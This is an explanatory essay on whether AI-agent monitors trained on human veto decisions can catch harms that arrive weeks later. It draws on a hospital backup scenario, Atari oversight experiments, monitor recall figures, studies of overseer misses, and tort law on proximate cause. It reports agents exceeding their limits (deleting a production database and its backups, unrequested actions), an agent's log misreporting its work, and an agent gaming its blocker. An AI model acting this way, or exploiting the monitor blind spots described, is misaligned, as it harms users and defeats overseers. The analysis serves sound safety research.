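# Can oversight trained on human judgments catch harms that arrive many steps later?

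## Monitors, vetoes and delayed harms

An AI agent takes a series of actions in some environment, such as a computer, a game or a road. Some of those actions can do damage, so developers often have a person or a program check an action before it runs and either allow or block it. The person is the overseer, the program is a monitor (many researchers say guard or guardrail), and a decision to block is a veto. One way to make a monitor is to train a model to predict human decisions, and a monitor made this way is called an imitating monitor. This seems a sensible way to stop damage that is immediate and that anybody watching could foresee. It is much less clear that it works for harm that appears weeks later, after other events and other people's decisions.

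### The hospital backup

Suppose a hospital has a software agent tidy its storage. The agent finds a scheduled job that restores each night's backup of the patient records to a spare disk, checks that the files are readable, and wipes the disk. The job takes up space, and nobody has looked at its reports for a year. The agent proposes removing it, the overseer approves, and nothing breaks. Later, a routine update makes new backups unreadable, and without the check nobody notices. Six weeks after the job was removed, a disk fails, the hospital loses the records, and a patient gets the wrong drug.

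Three variants will be useful. In the first, the storage system displays a warning about the backups a week before the disk fails, and a technician carelessly closes it unread. In the second, the disk never fails. An extortionist breaks into the network, encrypts the live records and demands money for the key, and the hospital turns to backups that do not open. In the third, the agents leave the test alone, but 200 of them, each tidying for a different department, each cut ten hours from how long the hospital keeps its backups, which falls from 90 days to under seven. The disk damages records for two weeks before it fails, so every surviving backup is a copy of damaged records.

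Lost records can realistically lead to a wrong drug. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, studied an unexpected outage of the critical care records system at a London hospital, when staff moved to paper charts. They found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy note across 47 patients, even though pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts. They found the errors by comparing the paper charts with the electronic prescriptions, which the invented hospital no longer has.

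### From human decisions to a monitor

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) described a simple form of the procedure in *Trial without Error* and tested it on Atari games. In a situation s, the agent proposes an action a, and the overseer sees both and allows or blocks the action. If the overseer blocks it, a safe action replaces it. Each pair (s, a) is stored with a label, blocked or allowed, and these labelled pairs are the veto data. Engineers then train a classifier on the veto data. Given a situation and an action, it returns a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as an estimate of P(veto | s, a), the probability that the overseer would block that action in that situation. Once the classifier does well on labelled decisions held back from training, it replaces the human overseer.

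Someone still has to set a threshold, the score above which the monitor blocks an action. Saunders and colleagues wanted no missed catastrophes, so they favoured a low threshold and accepted false alarms, with the option of raising it until the agent could learn its task. Moving the threshold changes how many actions the monitor blocks, but not how it ranks them. If overseers have nearly always let agents remove jobs that look unused, removing the backup test will get a low score, and any threshold low enough to block it will also block most of the ordinary tidying.

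Some monitors that stand in for a human work differently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a language model checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against written criteria. Human decisions are used to test the monitor. One test set holds 52 real actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. A quick first pass, instructed to err on the side of blocking, missed 6.6% of these and wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions in a separate sample. Adding a slower second check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The whole system's recall, meaning the share of truly harmful actions it catches, is therefore 83%, but this is measured only on actions that people noticed. A removal that nobody refused or flagged would not be in the test set, so missing it would not lower the measured recall.

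People also often miss visible dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a controlled study, the company had a vendor slip one clearly dangerous command into the prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Clicks like these would make poor veto data even for danger that is visible on the screen. The harder question is whether overseers who are paying attention can catch delayed harm, and assuming such attention is fairest to the method.

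*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a way to get such attention. An AI system would ask for approval before any consequential action, and the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks, perhaps by passing a quiz. An "allow" given on those terms would be worth much more than a click. But the talk's examples are large transactions and firing someone. Deleting an old test job does not obviously belong with them, so the system would ask about it only if somebody had already foreseen the later harm.

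### What a veto is, and what it is not

A veto differs from more familiar human judgments used in training, such as satisfaction ratings. An overseer with a veto decides beforehand whether something may happen at all, while a satisfaction rating is a reaction to something the person has already received. The hospital's staff, for example, might have been delighted with the tidy storage and rated it highly. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra training signal in a 2025 update, and the model became noticeably more flattering. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

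In a comparison, a person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the usual model of such choices, in which R is the value the person places on each piece of behaviour:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(2) − R(1)))

The probability of preferring one option to the other depends only on the difference between their values, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot reveal the point below which an action is unacceptable, since both options may be dreadful or both fine. A veto does set that threshold, but it requires people to judge an action on its own. The survey notes that such judgments are hard to make consistently because people have nothing to anchor them.

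The survey calls a verdict on a single piece of behaviour a critique. It lists emergency stops separately, as a by-product of a person acting for some other purpose. A veto resembles both, because it judges a single action, but the overseer issues it mainly to prevent harm and the label is a by-product. The label therefore reflects what the overseer foresaw and cared about at that moment.

### Four kinds of distance

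*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines a delayed harm as one whose cause has a non-immediate impact. This section uses a slightly fuller definition, in which a delayed harm appears only after further steps, events or choices have followed the action. The paper discusses delay together with decisions that look trivial individually but prove destructive in aggregate, such as those of a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped push up housing costs across the United States. Delay in time, the number of causal steps, dependence on other people's choices, and build-up from many small actions often occur together, but they can also occur separately, and each poses a different problem for an overseer.

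Delay alone may be the mildest problem. If an agent schedules the deletion of every patient record for six weeks from today, the overseer can see the harm as plainly as if the deletion ran tonight. But delay makes the overseer's mistakes harder to correct. The label "allowed" is stored on the day of the removal and stays there unless somebody traces the lost records back to it and changes it. The overseer never hears what happened, and so will allow the next removal too. Delay may also affect which actions people choose to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites researchers who had people mark good and bad moments within a recording of an agent, and who warned that labellers may concentrate on short-term actions that are easy to judge.

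Many causal steps can fit into very little time. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental firms, with a single call to its cloud provider. The provider's system let the same call delete the backups, and a 30-hour outage followed (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). An overseer would have needed to know how the provider treated backups to foresee all the damage. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, in which an agent changes the Python version of an entire machine to get one project running and breaks system services that depended on the old version. They expect a monitor that judges only the current state and action to pass this change as a harmless upgrade.

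The difficulty in judging a harm many steps away is first knowing how an action could lead to it, and then calculating how likely that is. Suppose the hospital's patient is harmed only if the backups go bad, the disk fails, no other copy exists, a doctor prescribes from memory, and nobody catches the mistake. If each has a one-in-three chance given the ones before it, the chance of harm is about 1 in 243. That is small, but perhaps still too large to accept just to gain some disk space. An overseer who doesn't know that the test is the hospital's only way of spotting bad backups will put the chance near zero and won't weigh it against the gain.

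In the cases of the careless technician and the extortionist, the harm also depends on another person's decision. That decision may be hard to predict, but an overseer could also predict it well and still allow the action, reasoning that the technician is responsible for reading warnings or that the extortionist is responsible for the crime. Better prediction would not fix this second kind of failure, because the overseer would be judging mainly who is responsible rather than how likely the harm is.

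Build-up is even stranger, because every overseer in the 200-agent variant may have judged correctly. Each cut shortens the 90-day backup period by ten hours, which is less than half a percent. If any one cut were left out, the hospital would still keep its backups for barely a week, too short a time to reach a copy from before the damage. So no single cut is a but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. The mistake is only in the total, which nobody submitted for approval.

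*StepSafe* (2026), a study of monitors that judge each step of an agent's work, points out that risk may accumulate over steps, in which case a monitor must look back at earlier actions. That helps when one agent makes all the cuts, but when 200 agents make one cut each, every agent's history contains only a single harmless change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why such harm escapes notice: no single event stands out, other influences make the cause hard to identify, and measuring the harm requires choosing a baseline and a duration. The baseline matters a great deal at the hospital, because an overseer who compares each new setting with yesterday's sees almost no change, while one who compares it with the original 90 days would probably have stopped the process around halfway. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024)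 applies the same idea to whole societies, where disruptions from AI could add up and interact until institutions and markets lose their resilience.

### The question

A monitor has to decide before the action runs, so its inputs can't include what happens afterwards. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a guard on labelled decisions to execute, ask or refuse. The guard's inputs are the user's task, the application, a stored note about the user, the earlier actions and their results, and the proposed action. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, supplies the task, the current screen state and the candidate action. If a monitor learns only from such records, any knowledge of what tends to happen weeks later must come from the labels.

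The question is therefore whether the stored human decisions carry information about the later harm and, if not, whether the monitor can get it elsewhere. In the example, suppose many tidying actions look equally routine but some end in lost records. If overseers blocked the harmful ones no more often than the harmless ones, their labels can't distinguish the two, and neither can a monitor that imitates the overseers perfectly. The monitor could instead get the information from written rules. Anthropic's default criteria require its monitor to block actions that make a system harder to watch or defend, such as disabling logging, and whoever wrote that rule had considered in advance what missing logs lead to. The monitor could also use a forecast. *JANUS* (2026) describes most existing guards as reactive, because they assess behaviour already on record while early signals may turn into harm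 only many steps later, and it trains guards to anticipate harm instead. Chen and colleagues use a world model, which predicts how the environment will change after an action.

Courts have long had to decide how far down a chain of events an act still counts. Besides but-for causation, they usually require proximate cause, a connection between act and harm close enough to carry liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* observes that the judges who apply these tests have no philosophical theory to defend and that their decisions have real consequences. The cases are therefore a long and useful record of how careful people judge distant harm, though only after it has happened.

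## What a human veto records

The imitating monitor comes from an attempt by Saunders and colleagues to have an agent learn a task without causing a single catastrophe in the process. Two of them, Saunders and Sastry, were the human overseers. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched a slowed-down Atari game and blocked every move that would have been catastrophic. A neural network trained on those decisions then took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

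Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as one. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the event was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, a chase game, it was losing a life on the first level. An agent with no overseer caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the monitor in place, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

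The Pong monitor also worked when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where points came more easily than on the second. An early version of the monitor blocked the usual way of dying to repeat the level, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen into the corner and waited there for the coyote. This position was unlike the rest of the training data, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no overseer.

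The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the monitor, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Labels like these are easy to correct because anyone who looks at the frame again can see the coyote, but someone who reviewed the approval to remove the hospital's backup test would see a reasonable decision about an unused job.

### Catastrophes with a last chance to stop them

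All the catastrophes in these experiments were what Saunders and colleagues call "locally avoidable", meaning that a correction just beforehand can still prevent them. For example, a paddle heading for the bottom of the screen can turn back at the last moment. The overseer therefore had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and supply a safe move, but needed no skill at the game. The researchers contrast this with losing a point in Pong. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the agent often cannot save the point, because it made its critical error hundreds of frames earlier. Preventing such losses takes much more understanding of the environment, and the researchers did not test whether their method could do it. They expected the method to be more useful for locally avoidable catastrophes.

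Whether a harm is locally avoidable depends on who can correct it. A technician who tried to restore a backup the day before the disk failed could still have saved the hospital's records. The overseer could not, because an overseer can only block what the agent proposes, and the agent had finished its tidying weeks before. In the Atari games, the agent was still playing when the catastrophe arrived, so the overseer still had a move to block.

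Delay also makes examples harder to collect. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time that a monitor requires as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person spends on one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of labelled catastrophes the monitor needs. For Pong, labelling took 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. ρ rose to around 100,000 once the agent had learned to keep its paddle out of the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. If ρ had been that high from the start, labelling would have taken 110 days, even for this simple task. N counts only the catastrophes that a person recognises. If an overseer recognises one delayed harm in five, they must watch 600 harmful actions to collect 120 examples, and the other 480 enter the training data labelled as safe.

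### Learning from choices and from emergency stops

Later researchers have used the same idea for agents that handle personal data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what information they would let an AI assistant share in various situations. They built a model that predicts a user's next answer from that user's earlier answers and those of similar people. It matched users' choices 85.1% of the time. But the researchers found that participants commonly gave too much access or too little, so the 85.1% measures how well the model reproduces people's choices, including the bad ones.

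Other researchers train the agent itself to avoid interventions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study the simplest kind, an emergency stop that a supervisor triggers when something bad happens. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise. They show that stops usually don't fully specify the task. If the supervisor stops a simulated lander only for descending too fast near the ground, the agent can avoid every stop by never landing. To address this, they combine the stops with an earlier policy that already contains some information about the task.

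Their analysis also applies to delayed harms. An action that never triggers a stop may still be worth avoiding because it leads to situations where a stop is unavoidable. A classifier trained on separate decisions cannot learn this, because the early action is labeled "allowed" in its data and isn't linked to the later stop. An agent that learns from whole runs can trace the stop back to the earlier action, which would be an advantage in the case of the lost Pong point.

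It would help less at the hospital, where the agent's run ended weeks before anyone had reason to intervene. These learning methods also usually discount later events. Saunders and colleagues gave their agents a discount of 0.99 per step, so a stop 500 steps later counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. They suggested that an agent with a good model of its environment might recognise catastrophic actions it had never tried, and later researchers have combined a learned blocker with a learned simulator.

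### Why a careful overseer allows a harmful action

Suppose the overseer pays attention and weighs costs sensibly. Blocking an action costs something, if only disk space and an annoyed colleague. Call this cost c, call the loss if things go wrong L, and let q be the overseer's own estimate of the probability of harm. The overseer blocks when

q × L > c

which is the same as q > c/L. Say that keeping the backup test costs the hospital $50 and losing the records costs $1 million. The overseer should then block the removal if the probability of harm is above 1 in 20,000. In the earlier example, the probability was about 1 in 243. That makes the expected loss around $4,100, so blocking is clearly right. But an overseer who doesn't know what the test is for might put the probability at one in a million. The expected loss is then $1, and allowing the removal is the sensible choice.

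A monitor trained on such decisions estimates P(q × L > c | s, a), the probability that a person's estimate of the danger is high enough to justify a block. The true probability of harm does not appear in the formula, so the monitor's score tracks it only as far as people's estimates do. The monitor will give a high score to a command that looks frightening but does nothing, and a low score to a dull one that removes the only warning of bad backups.

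The loss L also depends on the overseer's judgment. An overseer who would blame the careless technician or the extortionist for the lost records may count the loss as smaller than it is.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a monitor's test results. Of 200 harmful actions, 150 do their damage immediately and 50 do it weeks later. Overseers block 147 of the immediate ones (98%) and 10 of the delayed ones (20%). A monitor that copies the overseers perfectly catches the same 157, including only 10 of the 50 delayed harms. It agrees with 100% of the human decisions held back from training, the kind of test that Saunders and colleagues used to decide when the human could stop watching. If the agent's work later changes so that 150 of the 200 harms are delayed, the monitor will catch only 79, but it will still agree with the overseers 100% of the time.

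The example assumes that every overseer would allow the same 40 delayed harms. If overseers instead miss harms at random, a monitor can do better than the people it imitates. Suppose that one overseer in five would block any given delayed harm, while one in a hundred would block any given piece of harmless tidying. A well-trained monitor would score the delayed harms at about 0.2 and the tidying at about 0.01, so a threshold of 0.1 would catch all 50 harms. Tiredness and haste produce scattered mistakes like these, which a monitor can average out. But averaging can't correct a mistake that nearly all overseers make because they don't know what the backup test is for or regard the later damage as somebody else's doing.

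### Outcomes missing from the record

Engineers may be unable to correct the labels by checking them against what happened, because earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone gets to see. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) illustrates this problem, known as selective labels, with pretrial release. Nobody can learn whether a defendant would have turned up for trial unless the judge orders the release. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which compares it to verification bias in medicine. Estimates of a medical test's accuracy can be wrong because doctors establish the true diagnosis only for the patients they select for a definitive examination.

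A veto leaves the same kind of gap. If the overseer blocks the removal, the backup test keeps running and nobody finds out whether removing it would have made the hospital lose its records. The harms in the veto data are therefore all predicted, and none are confirmed. It is impossible to calculate a monitor's recall from its own working record, because nobody knows how many of the actions it blocked were harmful.

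Statistical corrections for missing outcomes usually require every kind of case to have some chance of having its outcome observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely reasonable, because some cases look so clear that people always decide them the same way. If overseers block every command that touches the payroll system, collecting more of their decisions won't show which of those commands would have been safe.

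People also act on information that the record leaves out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) illustrates this with a judge who has information the algorithm lacks. The hospital's overseer might block the deletion because they remember that a colleague set up the backup test after an earlier loss. If the stored pair contains only the job and its proposed deletion, the monitor receives the block without the reason for it.

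Allowed actions have outcomes, but a delayed outcome is hard to match to the label on the action that led to it. A released defendant is due in court on a known date, and a clerk can record under the defendant's name whether they appeared. But nothing on the hospital's failed disk refers to a deleted job. For chatbot ratings, some researchers have tried showing people the consequences before they judge.

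All of this is easy to overlook when training on decisions, because every action in the veto data is labeled with what the overseer decided, so the data look complete. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as evaluating a new system on data collected under the system one wants to improve. So if an imitating monitor somehow learned to block the delayed harms that people allow, a test against human labels would count each of those blocks as an error, and engineers might well train the ability away.

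### Many small risks

Judging actions one at a time can let through a large total risk, even when the overseer's estimates are accurate. Suppose the overseer blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm, and the agent proposes 200 independent actions with a 0.5% chance each. The overseer allows all of them. The chance that none causes harm is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. Unlike the 200 cuts to the hospital's backup period, each of these actions carries a small risk of its own.

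The overseer may be right to allow all 200 actions. If the 1% threshold is c/L, blocking them loses 200 × c, or 2L. Allowing them causes one harm on average, which loses only L. This reasoning fails when losses don't simply add up, for example because the first one closes the hospital. An organisation that will accept only a 1% chance of such a loss over the whole run must keep the risk of each action to about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. A person looking at a single command is unlikely to be able to tell a risk of 1 in 20,000 from one of 1 in 200, and both will probably appear as "allowed" in the veto data.

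### Assuming an adviser who avoids traps

Theoretical results on what an agent can achieve by asking for help depend heavily on who is helping. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies traps, which are situations that permanently reduce what an agent can achieve. In her example, one action earns a steady reward and the other leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. The agent can't find out which is which without trying them, so no algorithm can avoid traps in every environment by itself. Kosoy therefore lets the agent hand a move over to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. She proves that in the long run the agent does almost as well as the best possible behaviour, while handing over only a limited number of moves.

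The proof assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and has at least some small chance of taking the best action. The agent relies on this assumption to judge which actions are safe. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, and treats an action as safe if the adviser might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. When it can't establish that an action is safe, it delegates to the adviser. Kosoy defines a trap by its effect when the distant future counts as much as the present, so an action can be a trap whether the damage comes in six seconds or six weeks. The proof therefore assumes that the adviser can avoid delayed harms, which is the ability in question.

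The assumption is weaker than it may seem, because the adviser only has to avoid traps, not recognise them. A system administrator who never deletes a job without first finding out who wrote it would avoid this trap without imagining what follows. But that habit guides the administrator's own actions, and it may not help an overseer judge what someone else proposes. A person who would never have thought of removing the backup test may still approve the removal when an agent suggests it.

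In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help, and they don't require the mentor to be especially good. They score each step by the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet, so the product of the scores is the chance of getting through the whole run without one. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking is almost guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often and still end up almost as safe as the mentor.

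An agent that is as safe as its mentor may not be very safe. A mentor who runs a 0.5% risk of catastrophe at each of 200 steps avoids it 37% of the time, and an agent that matches the mentor exactly does no better. The agent in this model observes what the mentor would do but never the chance of catastrophe, so it cannot discover that the mentor is wrong.

### What people catch when they supervise agents

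Real overseers fall well short of Kosoy's adviser, although the evidence comes mostly from short experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Recent user studies measure how often people notice a problem they could, in principle, find at the time. These rates probably overstate how often people would catch delayed harm, because that takes the same attention and also requires foreseeing events that haven't happened.

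Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave twelve people a computer-use agent and three everyday tasks. Together, the participants and the agent failed one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two. The researchers later designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

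*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied defects that resemble delayed harm a little more closely, because nothing visibly went wrong. In the study, 36 people wrote small Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that still passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of theirs, and the six beginners fixed 17%. After missing a defect, participants still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed openly, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the effect holds, an overseer who sees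 mostly harmless tidying could miss more hidden problems.

Fatigue makes this worse. The testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described growing less careful and clicking through familiar requests. Some prompts would give even an alert reader too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports on agents and files partly to user review, and in 31 of them the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits every command in the script.

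People may do better when they judge larger pieces of work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of requests for single actions, though many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than a sense of danger. Overseeing an agent also helped people avoid manipulation in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), where participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent, all on web pages built to manipulate them. However, overseeing the agent also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

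Another idea is to have people decide in advance, when they can think about consequences without an agent waiting for an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Of this group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. About a third approved each of the other overreaching actions, such as adding travel insurance or reading bank transactions, except for a public post saying that the user was travelling, which 21% approved.

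Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action, and they usually approved.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of judging a single step. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. Across 80 participants and 960 decisions, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, 32.5% when they saw a full log of the earlier steps, and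 24.2% when they saw a display that put the combined effect into one statement. The difference between the log and the combined statement could be due to chance. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the combined statement.

More information clearly helped these participants, and a program could supply it because it all came from the agent's past. The hospital's overseer lacked some information of this kind. A good history might have shown that the backup test was the only check on the backups. It could not have shown the software update or the failing disk, so the overseer would still have had to imagine them.

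## Proximate cause and foreseeability in law

Suppose the patient who got the wrong drug goes to court. The agent can't be the defendant, because modern law holds only people and bodies such as companies and states responsible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The patient would have to sue the hospital or the agent's developer, probably for negligence, which means causing harm through a lack of reasonable care. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), American state courts require five things for such a claim: a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and an injury.

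Factual causation usually means but-for causation. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Grady, 2013) gives the example of a driver who hits a child while speeding near a school. A 90-foot skid mark suggests that a slower car would have stopped in time, so the speeding is a but-for cause. If the child jumped out directly in front of the car, a careful driver would have hit the child too, so the speeding made no difference.

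Removing the hospital's backup test is a but-for cause of the patient's injury, because somebody would otherwise have noticed the bad backups. But so are the software update, the invention of the drug and the patient's own birth. Judge William Andrews, dissenting from Cardozo (1928) in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, gave the example of a murder in Sarajevo that may be necessary to an assassination in London twenty years later. If every but-for cause carried liability, there would be almost no limit on who could be liable or for what. Courts therefore need a second test, and they have used several.

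### Direct consequences and foreseeable ones

In the *Polemis* case of 1921, dock workers carelessly let a rope sling knock a board into a ship's hold. The board struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have expected the spark, although a falling board might well have done some damage. England's Court of Appeal held the company that had chartered the ship liable for the whole loss, because the workers' carelessness made it responsible for every direct result, foreseeable or not.

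Simonds (1961), in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd*, rejected that rule on behalf of the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Australia. The case is known as the *Wagon Mound*, after a ship whose crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, made enquiries, concluded the oil would not burn and let the men resume. Two days after the spill, molten metal set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned.

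The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, a minor but foreseeable harm. Under *Polemis*, the fouling was enough to make the operators liable for the fire as well.

Simonds thought the *Polemis* rule unjust. In his hypothetical, B's carelessness does the same unforeseeable damage to A and to C, and also does A some small foreseeable damage. Under *Polemis*, A can recover for all the damage, including the unforeseeable part, while C can recover nothing. Simonds also complained that nobody could say what "direct" meant. The Privy Council therefore made liability depend on whether a reasonable person should have foreseen that kind of damage.

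Under this test, the patient's claim would not fail just because of the six weeks or the number of steps. Simonds wrote that people who could have foreseen the intervening events should not escape liability just because the harm was indirect. The hard part for the patient would be showing that somebody in the hospital's position should have foreseen those events.

### The foreseeable victim and the relevant risk

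In *Palsgraf*, a man carrying a small package jumped aboard a moving train in New York. Two railway guards helped him up and knocked the package onto the rails. It contained fireworks, though nobody could have told this from its newspaper wrapping. The fireworks exploded, and the shock knocked over scales further down the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf.

The majority ruled against her. Cardozo reasoned that negligence is always negligence towards somebody. The guards may have been careless with the man's package, but they could not have foreseen any danger to a woman standing far away, so they had done her no wrong. Because he found no negligence towards her, Cardozo did not need to decide whether it was the proximate cause of her injury.

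The hospital's patient would easily pass this test, because patients are the people hospital records most obviously protect. A historian who had planned to use the same records for a book might not pass it.

A further test compares the harm with the risk that made the conduct careless. Under section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Grady discusses an 1899 case in which a tree fell on a streetcar while its driver was speeding. At a lower speed he would not have been under the tree when it fell, so the speeding was a but-for cause. But speeding does not make a falling tree more likely to hit a streetcar, and the danger of falling trees is not why speeding is careless.

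Removing the backup test is careless because bad backups may then go unnoticed until somebody needs them. The lost records and the wrong drug both come from that risk. If a technician slipped on the stairs while going to collect the spare disk that the test no longer needed, the removal would again be a but-for cause, but not a proximate one, because the fall does not come from that risk.

The harm-within-the-risk test is the most useful of these for thinking about vetoes, because it starts from the reason for objecting to the act. But applying it requires knowing that reason, and the hospital's overseer didn't know it.

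### Limits set by policy

Andrews thought no formula could decide these cases. He wrote that judges use "proximate" to mean that they stop tracing events at some point, for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice. He called this "practical politics".

Andrews's example was New York's rule about fires, which dates from *Ryan v. New York Central* in 1866. If a railroad's sparks set fire to a man's haystack, and the fire spreads to his house and then his neighbour's, the man can recover from the railroad but the neighbour cannot, even though the railroad's carelessness plainly caused both losses. Andrews observed that all courts drew a line somewhere, though other courts drew it in different places.

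The US Supreme Court has repeatedly quoted Justice Holmes's 1918 remark that the general tendency of the law is not to go beyond the first step. It did so again in *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017). The city had sued banks over discriminatory mortgages, which it blamed for foreclosures, falling property values and lost tax revenue. The Court held that the banks' ability to foresee the losses was not enough, and that there also had to be some direct relation between their conduct and the city's injury.

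Andrews wanted judges to consider distance in time, because a longer gap makes it more likely that other causes affected the result. He also asked whether the act led to the outcome in a natural and continuous sequence and whether it was a substantial factor. These questions leave a lot of room for disagreement, and he admitted that the resulting line is uncertain and wavering. Courts have more specific rules for deciding whether another person's later act relieves the first actor of responsibility.

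### Two senses of "foreseeable"

These tests depend mostly on foreseeability, although policy sometimes overrides it. Owen (2009) cites an early version from 1850, when Baron Pollock, an English judge, thought that defendants should not be liable for consequences that no reasonable person would expect. But "foreseeable" can mean at least two things.

In the stronger sense, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have had it in mind before acting. In a weaker sense, it is foreseeable if that person would not dismiss it as highly unlikely once somebody suggested it. At the hospital, asking an overseer what could go wrong if the agent removes this job tests for the stronger sense, and asking whether removing it might let bad backups go unnoticed tests for the weaker one. A competent overseer could fail to think of the danger when asked the first question and still answer "yes, of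 course" to the second.

The Privy Council treated the *Wagon Mound* fire as unforeseeable in 1961, when the wharf's owners sued, and as foreseeable in 1966, when the owners of ships damaged in the fire brought a separate case and won. On the evidence in the second case, the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known that the oil could catch fire, though only in very exceptional circumstances. Stopping the spill would have cost nothing, so a reasonable person would not have ignored even a small risk. The wharf's owners had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, since their own welders had started it.

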